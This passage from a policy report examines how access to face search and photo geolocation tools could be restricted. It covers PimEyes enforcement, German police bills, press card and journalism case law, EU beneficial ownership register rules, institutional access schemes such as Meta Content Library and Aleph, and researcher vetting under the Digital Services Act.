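Could police search the web by face without such a database? AlgorithmWatch commissioned a technical opinion on this from the search engine researcher Dirk Lewandowski, and Lewandowski (2025), in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, concludes that they could not do so in practice. He counts any structured, searchable collection as a database, even a temporary one, and considers four ways round the problem:

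- Police could crawl the web afresh for each search, compare every face they found and delete it. A search would take months or years, and the web would change faster than the crawler could cover it.
- They could limit the crawl to certain sites. A single platform can hold billions of images, though, and the suspect may be on a site they left out.
- They could query platforms through programming interfaces, but few platforms offer these and those that do set strict limits.
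- They could send requests to ordinary image search engines. These match words or superficial visual features, so the right face would almost never be among the results.

The German parliament's research services asked three more experts, who agreed on the main point. The services' paper *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026) also records some possible workarounds, such as repeated, targeted queries to someone else's system. The experts considered these mostly theoretical, and the searches would still need an index, though it would belong to somebody else.

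When the Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on 21 September 2026, BKA vice-president Martina Link welcomed the option of using outside suppliers such as PimEyes, because the police would then not have to collect and store the pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids. Köver (2026) objects in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* that these suppliers break the AI Act when they build their collections. Link may be right about the wording, since the ban is aimed at systems that build or expand a database, and a customer who only searches does neither. But it would be odd for parliament to prohibit a service and then let the police subscribe to it.

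Apart from the police representatives, nearly all the experts wanted changes, and some wanted parliament to drop the proposed powers. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor who trains federal officials, rejected the government's reliance on court rulings about video surveillance and number-plate scanning. He argued that searching the internet by face affects more sensitive data, and that the bills set too low a bar for such searches. Alexander Poitz of the police union disagreed, saying the bills allowed searches only for a specific reason and under set conditions.

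There was no sign of a final vote on the three bills by early December 2026, so German police still had no general power to search the internet by face. Parliament has moved faster on related powers. A separate Federal Police law came to its final vote on 25 September, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). It allows biometric recognition on the force's own surveillance footage in cases of particular danger. On 13 November the Bundestag passed an intelligence reform that includes powers to match biometric data. PresseCop24's *NACHRICHTENDIENST-REFORM* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat has until 18 December to respond.

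### Why the EU ban has not stopped PimEyes

PimEyes looks like the service that the AI Act was meant to ban. In 2024, heise online predicted that such providers would have to leave the EU market when the ban took effect, but PimEyes still sells subscriptions there.

One reason is that for more than a year nobody in Germany was in charge of enforcing the ban. Each member state had to name an authority, and Germany gave the job to its Federal Network Agency only in summer 2026. The agency can demand documents from PimEyes and decide whether the ban applies, and it does not have to wait for complaints. Köver reported in October that it had received one complaint. The agency would not say whether it was investigating.

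The longer record of enforcing the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) against PimEyes is discouraging. In July 2020 Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, complained to the Hamburg data protection authority that PimEyes was processing his face without permission. According to a case log kept by the privacy group noyb, which took up his complaint, the authority said in August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision. The Polish regulator could step in only if PimEyes had an establishment in Poland, so in October 2023 noyb sent the Hamburg authority details from the Polish company register. Over the years PimEyes also gave addresses in the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai.

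The authority closed the case in November 2025. It thought PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered Marx's request for access and deletion, but it only sent the company an "information letter". It told Ersen that further action had no prospect of success because PimEyes was based outside the EU (Ersen 2026, *KI-Gesichtserkennung*).

Marx sued the authority in April 2026, with support from noyb and the Chaos Computer Club. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* suggests that regulators could freeze the company's money in Europe, order its service providers to delete data, or act against its Georgian managing director personally. It points out that other authorities have fined Clearview, another company outside the EU. Because collecting a fine is harder than imposing one, freezing money and issuing orders to service providers seem more promising. PimEyes can quickly change the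 address on its website, but it can't easily sell to Europeans without payment companies. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, at least six years after he made it.

### The case for closing face search to everyone

Privacy groups want PimEyes to stop operating rather than vet its customers better, and they object to the collection of faces as much as to the searches. To find one fugitive, the service has to measure billions of faces, almost all belonging to people who are not suspected of anything and never agreed to it. Those people would still be in the collection even if only approved users could search it. noyb's chairman, Max Schrems, calls this mass surveillance of private individuals.

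The Chaos Computer Club adds that people have no good way to protect themselves. They can use an ad blocker or an anonymisation service against online tracking, but kantorkel (2026) notes in *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* that a face is difficult to change or hide. A stranger can photograph anyone who goes out in public and look them up.

The Club would apply the ban to the police as well. "Regardless of who operates them: biometric mass surveillance is unlawful," Marx says in heise online's *Study*. He warns that police who used PimEyes or Clearview would legitimise an illegal business. At the September hearing, Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch said the German bills' rules on deleting data would achieve little, because people would have to assume that their faces were already in the database. Some might withdraw from public life as a result, she said.

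Events in Russia support vetting the police too. NTechLab's face search app became notorious after its launch in 2016 because people used it to expose sex workers and protesters. Two years later the company announced that it would withdraw the technology from public use, and sold it to customers including the Moscow city government, which put it into 200,000 cameras. A lawyer who advises victims of domestic violence told AlgorithmWatch that police then used images from those cameras to help abusive husbands find wives who had fled to the capital, and that the husbands only had to report them missing. Taking the app away from the public did not protect these women, because their husbands could get the police to search for them.

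A complete ban would also end some valuable investigations. Investigators could still compare two photographs without a database, but they would first need to know whom to compare. The podcast team had an old wanted picture but no candidate until it used PimEyes. Opponents of face search can reply that one arrest, or even a few dozen, does not justify measuring everybody's face. The Klette case can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on how people weigh privacy against unsolved crimes.

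A ban that regulators do not enforce is worse than either side's preferred outcome, because it deters people who try to follow the law while stalkers can still pay for a search. German police stay away from PimEyes because they need a legal basis to use it, and a newsroom's lawyers may tell its reporters to avoid it too.

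## Press cards and tests of journalistic purpose

A supplier that wants to admit journalists, but not everyone who can afford a PimEyes subscription, has to work out who is a journalist. A press card is the obvious evidence because it carries a name and photograph, comes from someone other than the applicant, and can be quick to check. But the rules for getting one differ between countries, and issuers intended it for other uses, such as getting a photographer past a police cordon.

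### Who can get a press card

France, Germany and the United Kingdom all leave the decision mainly to the news industry.

| | France | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the card | A commission of employers' and journalists' representatives | Journalists' unions and publishers' associations | Employers, unions and other bodies in the UK Press Card Authority |
| Work rule | Journalism is the main paid activity and the main source of income | Journalism is the main occupation | Newsgathering is all or a significant part of the person's work |
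| Freelancers | Yes, if they meet the income rule | Yes, if journalism is their main occupation | Yes, usually through a union or association |

People can work as journalists without any of these cards. In Germany anyone may call themselves a journalist, and some organisations sell their own press cards on easier terms than the unions do. An American software company would have to know which German cards involve a real check.

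The rules on work and income exclude many open-source investigators. Someone who teaches three days a week and geolocates videos of air strikes on the other two earns a living as a teacher. A blogger may earn nothing from publishing, and a researcher at a human rights group may earn a full-time salary, but not from a news organisation. The British rule is the most flexible of the three, since a significant part of someone's work can be less than half, but it still doesn't suit volunteers.

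Press cards are also a problem for exiled journalists, who may hold one from the government they fled or from an association it controls. To get a new one, they usually need paid journalistic work, which is hard to find in a second language. The International Federation of Journalists has a card that is recognised across borders, but it is only available to members of its affiliated unions.

Some people who hold press cards are people a supplier might prefer to refuse. A celebrity photographer can hold the same card as a war crimes reporter, and could use a photo geolocation tool for work to find an actress's house.

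### The legal objection to licensing journalists

Press cards become a more serious legal problem when people need one to work. Costa Rica's Law 4420 allowed only members of the national association of journalists, the Colegio de Periodistas, to work as reporters, and members generally needed a journalism degree. The law defined a practising journalist partly by main source of income, much as France does. Unlike in France, where reporters can work without a card, anyone who worked as a reporter in Costa Rica without belonging to the Colegio risked prosecution.

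Costa Rica asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights whether this was compatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. The Court held in Advisory Opinion OC-5/85 (1985) that it was not.

The law's defenders had argued that journalism was a profession like any other and could be licensed, as law and medicine routinely are. The Court replied that the Convention does not specifically guarantee the practice of law or medicine, but it does guarantee everyone the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, which is what journalists do. In the Court's view, a professional journalist is someone who exercises this freedom in a "continuous, regular and paid manner", so a state that licenses journalists is deciding who may fully exercise a right that belongs to everybody.

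The Colegio also said that licensing raised ethical standards and protected reporters from their employers. The Court accepted both aims but said that a restriction has to be necessary as well as useful, and that a law could protect the independence of everyone who practises journalism without limiting the practice to a small group. It did not object to professional associations as such, or to a code of ethics with penalties.

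Costa Rica had exempted columnists and commentators from membership, and some argued that ideas could therefore circulate freely. In reasoning that bears directly on search tools, the Court said the exemption was not enough because the Convention protects the search for information as well as the expression of opinions.

People who are refused an account because they lack a press card can still report, so a company's card requirement differs from what Costa Rica did. However, the opinion says that the Convention prohibits "private controls" that impede the circulation of information, and that states must prevent them. This is a weak basis for challenging one supplier's refusal, but the challenge would be much stronger if a law made every supplier demand the same card.

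The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, takes a similar position in its General Comment 34 (2011). Paragraph 44 describes journalism as "a function shared by a wide range of actors", including bloggers and others who publish their own work. General state systems for registering or licensing journalists are incompatible with the Covenant. Limited accreditation is allowed only where it is necessary to give journalists privileged access to certain places or events, and the criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory.

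The free expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in *Right to Blog* (2018) that authorities should require press cards only where space is short or there is a risk of disruption. It says that any applicant who meets the minimum legal requirements, including bloggers, should get a card automatically, and that the conditions should not include a journalism degree or membership of a professional association.

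These rules suit a press gallery with a limited number of seats. A search tool has no such limit, and the reason for restricting it is the harm it can do to the people in the photographs. A government that wanted to limit face search to accredited journalists would therefore have to justify the restriction under the Covenant's general test, which allows necessary limits to protect other people's rights, rather than simply rely on the exception for places and events. It could probably show that some limit is needed to protect people from stalkers, but it would struggle to show that only people with press cards can be trusted.

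### How European courts decide what counts as journalism

Europe's two highest courts on these questions have both looked at what people do rather than their profession. In *Buivids* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered the case of a Latvian man who filmed police officers at a station while they took his statement, then posted the video on YouTube. The Court held that, although he was not a professional journalist, he could benefit from the exemptions for journalism in data protection law if his sole purpose was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public. It left the Latvian courts to decide whether it was, and warned that not everything people post online is journalism.

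In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to a request for information. A Hungarian human rights group suspected that police kept appointing the same few defence lawyers, and asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of times each had been appointed. Two departments refused, and the Court found that Hungary had violated the group's freedom of expression. It considered why the group wanted the information, whether the information was of public interest, whether it was ready and available, and whether the group was acting as a public watchdog. It said academic researchers, authors and popular social media users could also be watchdogs.

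Suppliers could use the definition of journalism in the two judgments, which is fairer than requiring a payslip. Volunteers, exiles and human rights researchers could all qualify under it. Neither judgment, however, gives anyone a right to an account with a private company.

The definition is harder to apply at sign-up than in court. The judges in *Buivids* knew which video Buivids had made and that he had published it. A supplier has to decide before the search, when it may have only the applicant's account of what she plans to do. Publication isn't enough to show a good purpose either, since the Dvach users who exposed women from pornographic videos were also disclosing information to others. A supplier therefore needs to ask about the public interest in the planned work and look at what the applicant has published before. These checks work reasonably well for an established blogger but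 badly for someone on a first investigation.

### When the state can take the credential away

A supplier could avoid these judgments by accepting a credential from the government. A dispute in Washington in autumn 2026 shows the risk.

In September, President Trump revoked the White House press credentials, known as hard passes, of journalists from CNN, MS NOW and Politico. The ban covered more than 70 people. He told reporters he was responding to "two years of unfair and negative coverage", according to WQCS's *Judge orders Trump administration to restore journalists' access to White House* (2026). After the three outlets sued, the Justice Department said their reporting had endangered national security and argued that access to the White House was a privilege, not a right.

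Judge Timothy Kelly, a Trump appointee, ordered the White House to return the passes on 24 September, five days after the revocation. He found that the outlets would probably prove that the White House had denied them due process, which includes notice and a chance to respond. He was sceptical of the security argument, partly because the reporters who wrote the stories in question did not hold hard passes.

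On 13 October he extended the protection while the case continues and said the ban probably violated the outlets' freedom of speech. According to the National Newspaper Association's (2026) summary of the ruling, the government can limit access to areas closed to the public, but not because it disagrees with a speaker's views. The Justice Department gave notice of an appeal the next day, according to KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026).

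The order did not restore the outlets' access to the Oval Office and Air Force One, and in late October they asked the court to let them back into the press pool, the rotating group that covers the president in small spaces, according to Boston 25 News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent*. Kelly seemed less sympathetic to this request. At a hearing on 2 December, he questioned whether it mattered which journalists were in the pool, since the public would still get their pictures and accounts, according to International Business Times UK's *'Severe Retaliation'*. The Pentagon is defending its credential policy in a separate case, after a judge found in March that the policy violated free speech and due process, according to Associated Press' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* (2026).

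If a face search company had used the hard pass as its proof of eligibility, more than 70 working journalists would have lost their accounts as a result of the president's decision, though nobody had accused them of misusing a search tool. The reason would have been that a politician disliked their coverage, and critical reporters are the most likely to investigate officials.

The journalists did have a remedy because the US Constitution binds the government, but it does not bind private suppliers in the same way. If a company closed a reporter's account because its police customers disliked her work, she might have only the company's own terms of service to rely on. A supplier that wants to be fair would have to voluntarily promise notice, reasons and an appeal.

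### From public registers to legitimate interest

The EU already uses a test of journalistic purpose to control access to registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies. These registers have some of the same uses and dangers as face search. An investigator can use them to trace a shell company to a person, but the people named in them may not want strangers to know what they own.

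The EU has tried three sets of rules for access to company ownership registers. A 2015 directive required member states to create the registers and give access to members of the public with a "legitimate interest", which it did not define. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* says that investigative journalists and civil society groups often could not get the information or use it effectively. In 2018 the EU dropped the test and opened the registers to everyone. That year Transparency International's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a major agricultural company.

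Public access to beneficial ownership registers in the EU ended in November 2022, when the EU Court of Justice ruled in *WM and Sovim*, two cases from Luxembourg, that opening the registers to everyone violated the rights to privacy and data protection. The court reasoned that a potentially unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances. One plaintiff had argued that this exposed owners to kidnapping. Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) calls that fear overstated, because the registers do not show anyone's net worth and owners can usually give a work address.

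The Court acknowledged in paragraph 74 that journalists and civil society organisations working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the registers. At least eight countries nonetheless suspended public access immediately, without preserving access for either group. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* reports that Malta then rejected requests from at least one media outlet and one civil society organisation. In Cyprus, journalists paid the fee but could not find out who owned the companies they were investigating.

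### The journalists' route in Directive (EU) 2024/1640

In 2024, the EU replaced public access to beneficial ownership registers with a more detailed test. Article 12 of the new directive, the European Union's *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), presumes that people have a legitimate interest if they are doing journalism, reporting or any other form of expression in the media that is connected with preventing or combating money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. It presumes the same for civil society organisations and academics with that connection. Anyone else can apply case by case.

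This definition is mainly a purpose test, although the register also considers the applicant's "function or occupation". The definition does not mention a press card, a degree or an employer. It could cover a blogger who investigates corruption, but not a sports journalist who never reports on it.

Article 13 of the European Union's *Procedure for the verification and mutual recognition of a legitimate interest* (2024) requires the applicant to prove her identity and send documents about her work. Unlike most other applicants, she does not have to explain her interest in a particular company. This helps investigators, who often don't know which company they are looking for until they have searched several.

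Since 10 November 2026, registers have had to answer within 12 working days. They can take another 12 if requests surge, and 12 more if the surge continues. Asking for further documents adds seven. An applicant could therefore wait up to 43 working days, or more than eight weeks, which is too long for most news stories.

A successful applicant gets a certificate that lasts three years, and the register must answer her later requests within seven working days. Registers in other member states must accept the certificate as proof that she is a journalist, so she doesn't have to prove it again in each country. She has to report changes such as a new job, and the register can recheck that she is a journalist, normally no sooner than a year after granting access.

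Registers can refuse access only on listed grounds, including a reasonable concern that the applicant will use the information for something unconnected with money laundering or the related crimes. They must give reasons for a refusal, and the applicant must be able to challenge it before a court or an administrative body. Registers can also withdraw access later on the same grounds.

The directive also covers the query log. Registers must record who consults them, and under data protection law an owner can ask who has looked at their entry. If a journalist or civil society organisation searched, the register may reveal only their function or occupation. It must also avoid alerting the company when someone searches. This is a good compromise, but in a small country with three reporters who cover corruption, an owner who learns that a journalist looked may be able to guess which one.

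The scheme has all seven parts of a complete requester gate, from proof of identity to appeal, and a face search supplier could copy much of it. The supplier would have to be more careful about scope. A register gives the certificate holder a name, a month and year of birth, nationality, a country of residence and the size of a stake. A face search can lead to a woman's workplace, so allowing someone to search for three years without giving reasons would be much riskier. The supplier would also have to define acceptable purposes itself. Money laundering is a fairly narrow subject, but investigators use photographs to document war crimes, find missing people and check whether a viral video is genuine.

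### How the registers work in practice

The directive gave member states until 10 July 2026 to adopt the detailed access rules. On 25 September the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 of the 27 because they had not reported doing so in full. In *Two months on*, Abbott Pugh (2026) checked what those countries had done by 25 November, their deadline to reply. Only Austria had new rules in operation. Greece had passed a law but not yet opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had closed a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. He found no new step in the other eleven, though some of the 18, such as France and Luxembourg, already gave access to people with a legitimate interest under older rules.

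A government can easily defeat the purpose of such a scheme, as Greece did. In late 2025, shortly before the deadline to open its corporate ownership register to people with a legitimate interest, it changed the law so that they also needed a prosecutor's order. A reporter looking into the business interests of a prosecutor's family would have needed another prosecutor's permission. Journalists were still effectively locked out in June 2026, according to Dnews' *Greece Keeps Journalists Locked Out of Corporate Ownership Registry*.

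Ireland used to have a purpose test for access to its beneficial ownership register that few journalists could pass. Applicants had to show that the company was connected with someone convicted of money laundering or terrorist financing, or with assets in a high-risk country outside the EU, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. Investigative reporters usually need the information before there is a conviction, and their work may lead to one. New rules in 2026 dropped this condition. Journalists still have to apply and wait for a certificate, but they can appeal to the District Court if the registrar refuses, according to Mondaq's *Ireland Implements New Rules Regarding Third-Party Access To Beneficial Ownership Registers*.

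Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* provides the best evidence on what applicants go through. The organisation tried to get information in 14 countries in 2025, before the new procedure applied. Sweden granted access immediately, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Hungary took four months and then refused, asking for proof of close ties to the company. Ireland refused on the day of the request. Germany had not replied to a March request when the organisation published its results that autumn.

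Many of the obstacles were unrelated to the applicant's purpose. Nearly all the online portals required an electronic identity from an EU country, which excluded journalists and civil society groups from elsewhere. Spain's login did not work, and its register accepted applications only in Spanish. Lithuania's form for general access had more than 20 questions. Most countries that charged a fee took a few euros per extract, but Finland charged €200 for general access. Transparency International has staff who can deal with these obstacles, but a freelancer who needs one answer quickly may give up.

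The new directive should remove some of these obstacles, but the 12-day deadline is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to say whether registers will meet it. Much will depend on the documents officials ask for. In the 2025 test, Austria requested the applicant's employment contract, and France accepted one as proof that she belonged to the organisation. Freelancers and volunteers have no such contract. If registrars keep asking for one, they will exclude many of the same people as a press card requirement would, even though the law no longer requires a job in journalism. Published investigations would be better evidence of purpose, and most established freelancers could supply them.

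## Accounts tied to a university, newsroom or charity

With an institutional account, a supplier gives access to an organisation, which passes it to named members and takes responsibility for them. The supplier can then rely on an employer to vouch for a journalist instead of judging her work itself. Clearview's contracts with police agencies work this way, as do some services for newsrooms and universities.

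### How an institutional account works

A complete arrangement has five steps, though many suppliers leave some out.

1. The organisation applies. The supplier checks that it exists and does the right kind of work. MuckRock, an American service that hosts documents and public records requests, looks for a history of posting carefully checked primary sources in the public interest. It accepts universities, legal clinics and non-profits as well as newsrooms.

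2. The organisation signs a contract. This sets out what members may do with the tool and what happens if they break the rules.

3. It names its users. Usually an administrator invites colleagues and removes them when they leave.

4. Each user proves membership. The easiest proof is an email address at the organisation's domain, and MuckRock lets verified organisations admit anyone who has one. OpenSanctions' *Free and non-commercial use* explains that this sanctions database automatically issues free search keys to people at many newsrooms, charities and universities, including members of GIJN, the Global Investigative Journalism Network. A letter from an editor can also describe the person's role and project, but someone has to check that it is genuine.

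5. The organisation answers for misuse. The supplier can close everyone's access or make a claim under the contract, which gives managers a reason to supervise their staff.

Suppliers like institutional accounts because one check covers many people. At MuckRock, every member of a verified newsroom gets verified status, and MuckRock's *Free the Docs* puts the usual wait for verification at one business day. A supplier can also hold a newsroom or university liable, since it has money and a reputation to lose.

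An institutional email address is weak evidence of someone's role because it proves only that they have a mailbox there. A newspaper's advertising staff may share a domain with its reporters, and a first-year student may share one with a professor.

Institutional accounts also exclude people who investigate without an employer, such as freelancers, volunteers and reporters between jobs. A small group that uses free email accounts may fail the domain check even if its work is excellent. MuckRock makes an exception for established freelancers who have reported for outlets that meet its standards, but a volunteer who publishes only on her own site would probably not qualify.

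OpenSanctions accepts a byline or portfolio from freelancers who apply for a free key. It refuses free keys for hobby projects, coursework and open-source investigations for paying clients, but anyone can download the whole database for non-commercial use. A face search company can't offer a similar download to the people it rejects, because making its collection public would defeat the purpose of vetting.

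### InVID-WeVerify and photo geolocation

InVID-WeVerify is a browser extension for checking photos and videos. The French news agency AFP has developed it with research partners and EU funding since 2017. Anyone can install it and use basic tools such as reverse image search, but some advanced features require registration as a journalist, fact-checker or researcher.

One of the locked features is the Geolocalizer, a photo geolocation tool from the Greek research centre CERTH. It returns coordinates, a rough level of confidence and similar pictures for comparison. Bellingcat's *InVID*, a guide to the plugin, gives its usual accuracy as about 25 kilometres for landmarks and distinctive skylines, and says it is less accurate for rural and indoor scenes. The European Broadcasting Union's *veraAI Tutorial 6* (2025) presents it as a way to check whether an image shows a particular place. At that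 accuracy, the tool could show that a video was filmed in a different country from the one claimed, but it would seldom help a stalker find the street where a woman lives.

Applicants register with a professional email address. Once approved, they enter the address and a code they receive by email. Their employer does not have to apply or sign anything, and may not know that they have registered. This keeps the check simple, but it does not make the organisation responsible for its members, as an institutional account would.

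The plugin's Chrome Web Store listing, *Fake news debunker InVID WeVerify VeraAI*, says that some features are limited to these professions to avoid misuse and because they need a lot of computing power. It names a social network analysis tool and tools for comparing images, but not the Geolocalizer. That tool may be locked partly because it is still experimental. *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged process in which new features are evaluated and beta tested before public release, to limit the harm from false positives. If immaturity were the only reason for the lock, developers could open the tool to everyone once it worked well, but greater accuracy would also make it more useful to stalkers.

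According to Bellingcat, before uploading a photo the plugin removes its metadata and disguises the file name, and CERTH deletes its numerical representation of the picture after 30 days. These steps protect a journalist's sources, but they could also make an abusive search harder to investigate.

AP Verify, from the American news agency Associated Press, is closer to a full institutional account. NewscastStudio's *AP launches AP Verify to support digital content authentication in newsrooms* (2025) reports that AP's own journalists used it, including to authenticate footage of a flood in Texas, before the agency offered it to other media organisations. It combines AI geolocation and landmark detection with older methods such as reverse image search, and AP provides training. Brooker's *AP launches verification dashboard for publishers to meet ‘demand for authenticity’* reports that the dashboard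 is for subscribers and alerts users when a colleague is already checking the same content. A freelancer would presumably need access through a newsroom.

### What happened when Meta closed CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle let people follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists and researchers relied on it to find rumours and see which pages were promoting them. Meta, which owns both platforms, closed it in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*, describes the closure as part of a wider loss of access, since Twitter, now X, had withdrawn its free data service for academics the year before. The verification tool InVID-WeVerify still has a feature for analysing CrowdTangle exports.

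Meta's replacement, the Meta Content Library, also covers public posts. It is not a face search or photo geolocation tool, but it is relevant here because it has strict institutional requirements for access, unlike the earlier tool, which newsrooms used.

Meta now accepts applicants from two kinds of institution. Academic institutions must be accredited, able to grant degrees and not-for-profit. Other institutions must be not-for-profit and have scientific or public interest research as their main purpose or core activity. Most newspapers and commercial broadcasters are therefore ineligible, whatever their reporters are investigating. A non-profit newsroom might qualify if it could show that public interest research was central to its work. The application form lists journalism and fact-checking as areas of expertise, so a journalism professor can apply to study a rumour even though most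 newspaper reporters cannot use the library to investigate it.

In a letter on US senator Chris Coons's website, Meta said that people without an academic or non-profit affiliation could still use Insights, part of its Business Suite, or work with third parties. Insights helps advertisers analyse their advertising and audiences, so it is little use to a reporter following a rumour across other people's pages. Working with a university may help, but the reporter then depends on the academic partner's interests and timetable.

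The eligibility rule makes clear who is excluded, but there appears to be no public survey or count of how many newsrooms lost access or how many investigations suffered.

In the application, the lead researcher gives an organisational email address and describes the project and the data it needs. Meta also asks for a link to the applicant's page on the organisation's website, and does not accept a personal website or social media profile instead. Applicants without a staff page can explain why, but may have to send more documents.

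A French secure data centre, CASD, reviews the application in two to three weeks, and Meta then takes another two to three weeks to process it. The lead researcher can invite colleagues, but their review starts only after the lead's approval. CASD can ask for more information twice. If the application is still incomplete after that, it fails and the researcher must start again. Meta's guide does not describe an appeal.

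The outside review is useful because Meta has an interest in who studies its platforms. The Institute for Social Research's *ICPSR to facilitate researcher access to Meta's API Products* (2023) describes an arrangement in which ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, assessed applicants before CASD took over. But CASD's approval alone does not open the account. Meta also does its own checks, which take two to three weeks, and its guide does not explain what they cover.

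Researchers accept Meta's terms individually. An institution signs a separate agreement only if it wants or needs one, and that agreement can cover several projects. Meta relies on institutions to show that applicants are genuine researchers, but does not always require them to accept liability.

### Journalists as the vetting body

Aleph is a searchable repository of company records, court files, leaks and other documents. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), an investigative journalism organisation, built it and decides who can use the restricted parts. OCCRP (2025) reported more than 24,000 users. Aleph can read text in scanned pages but does not match faces or locate photos, so it is relevant here only as an example of restricted access, like Meta's library.

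Anyone can search Aleph's public records without an account. According to Bellingcat's *OCCRP Aleph*, people must submit evidence of previous work, the name of their organisation and their role there to export results or create a research workspace. Certain datasets are open only to approved users, and GIJN's *Tipsheet for Reporters*, by OCCRP's chief data editor, says only a few vetted reporters can see some of the data. OCCRP's *How to create an account or reset your password* describes separate groups for journalists, researchers and non-governmental organisations, and says staff judge applications case by case.

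A photo geolocation supplier could use similar access levels, limiting searches for homes to vetted people but letting fact-checkers who only need to locate a landmark start without waiting for a full review.

An experienced investigative journalist can read an applicant's portfolio and judge whether the applicant checks facts and protects sources. But OCCRP also publishes investigations, and its staff might find it easier to trust reporters they already know than competitors or strangers. Its access rules contain no evidence that this happens, but outsiders would struggle to find out. GIJN's *Aleph Pro Tutorial* says that applicants must meet a set of criteria but doesn't list them.

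Reviewing applicants also costs money. OCCRP launched Aleph Pro, a new version of Aleph, in December 2025 and plans to charge businesses that make money from investigations. OCCRP writes in *Aleph Pro* that grants no longer guarantee a stable future. Its past funders include the US State Department, so a vetting system run by journalists may still depend partly on government money.

Other organisations can run their own repositories and set their own rules. More than 60 were using Aleph's open-source software by April 2025, and OCCRP's *About Aleph* lists the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network and Code for Africa among the organisations with public sites. Aleph Pro is not open source, but a separate group maintains an open-source version of Aleph called OpenAleph. This limits OCCRP's power over people it rejects, but another organisation running the software would not automatically have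 OCCRP's leaked files.

### Cost, freelancers and people who leave

The three schemes make different demands on applicants.

| | InVID-WeVerify | Meta Content Library | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Photos and videos, with photo geolocation | Public Facebook and Instagram posts | Company records, leaks and other documents |
| Cost | Free | Free on Meta's own platform | Free for non-profit journalism; some businesses may pay |
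| Waiting time | None stated | Four to six weeks for the lead researcher | None stated |
| Freelancers | Need a professional email address | Need a qualifying institution | Case by case, with previous work as evidence |
| Applicants outside Europe and North America | No country limit stated | Accepted, except from places under certain sanctions | No country limit stated |
| When someone leaves | No procedure stated | Lead researcher must tell Meta | No procedure stated |

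Researchers who prefer to work outside Meta's systems can analyse data from its library on a University of Michigan platform. This may cost more, because the platform began charging research teams a monthly fee in 2026, according to Archivarix, a directory of archives.

Meta's long wait for approval is tolerable for a university project, since access lasts two years, but not for a newsroom checking a rumour that day. OCCRP promises only a timely response to applications for Aleph. A freelancer has the best chance with Aleph because OCCRP considers her previous work, though the application form still has fields for an organisation and a role.

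Language and sanctions matter more for applicants outside Europe and North America. Meta accepts applications only in English, while Aleph's interface is available in six languages, including Arabic, and InVID-WeVerify's in ten. Meta also refuses researchers if they or their institutions are in a jurisdiction under US, British, EU or UN sanctions. This can exclude a researcher because of a government she criticises. If she goes into exile, she can apply only after joining a qualifying institution elsewhere.

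When someone leaves a research team that uses Meta's library, the lead researcher must notify the company. If the lead forgets, the former member might keep access until the two-year access period ends. Researchers who move to another institution and still need access must apply again, which can delay their work.

At MuckRock, people who leave a newsroom can no longer edit documents they published through it. OCCRP manages Aleph users and their groups through a central sign-on system, so it can remove someone from a restricted group in one place. But it first has to learn that they have left.

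An employee who still has access to a photo geolocation tool after leaving could use it to look for someone's home under the old employer's name. InVID-WeVerify's emailed codes are a simple safeguard, because a person who loses the mailbox can no longer receive a new code. They work less well at a university that lets graduates keep their addresses than at a newspaper that closes mailboxes promptly.

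## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also ties some access to an institution, but a public authority, rather than the company that holds the data, decides who can access the most sensitive data. Article 40 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to share data with people who research systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to elections and gender-based violence. The law is relevant here because it sets out the most detailed public procedure for vetting people who want sensitive information. It does not give anyone a face search or photo geolocation tool, and a reporter cannot use it to identify a soldier in a video.

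The duty to share data applies to services that reach more than 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them.

### Two routes to a platform's data

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the service, such as posts anyone can read. Researchers apply to the platform, and the platform decides. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. A researcher must:

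- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information
- show that the data is necessary and proportionate for research on systemic risks
- use it only for that research.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as what individual users saw, the results of a platform's experiments with new features, and its records of removed posts. Applicants must meet the same conditions, belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises compliance with the DSA. Successful applicants become vetted researchers for only one project on one platform.

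The platform under study decides whether a researcher's purpose qualifies for access to its public data. Access to non-public data also depends on the researcher's status, and the final decision rests with a regulator, the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base. That country is usually Ireland, whose media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025.

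### How an application for non-public data works

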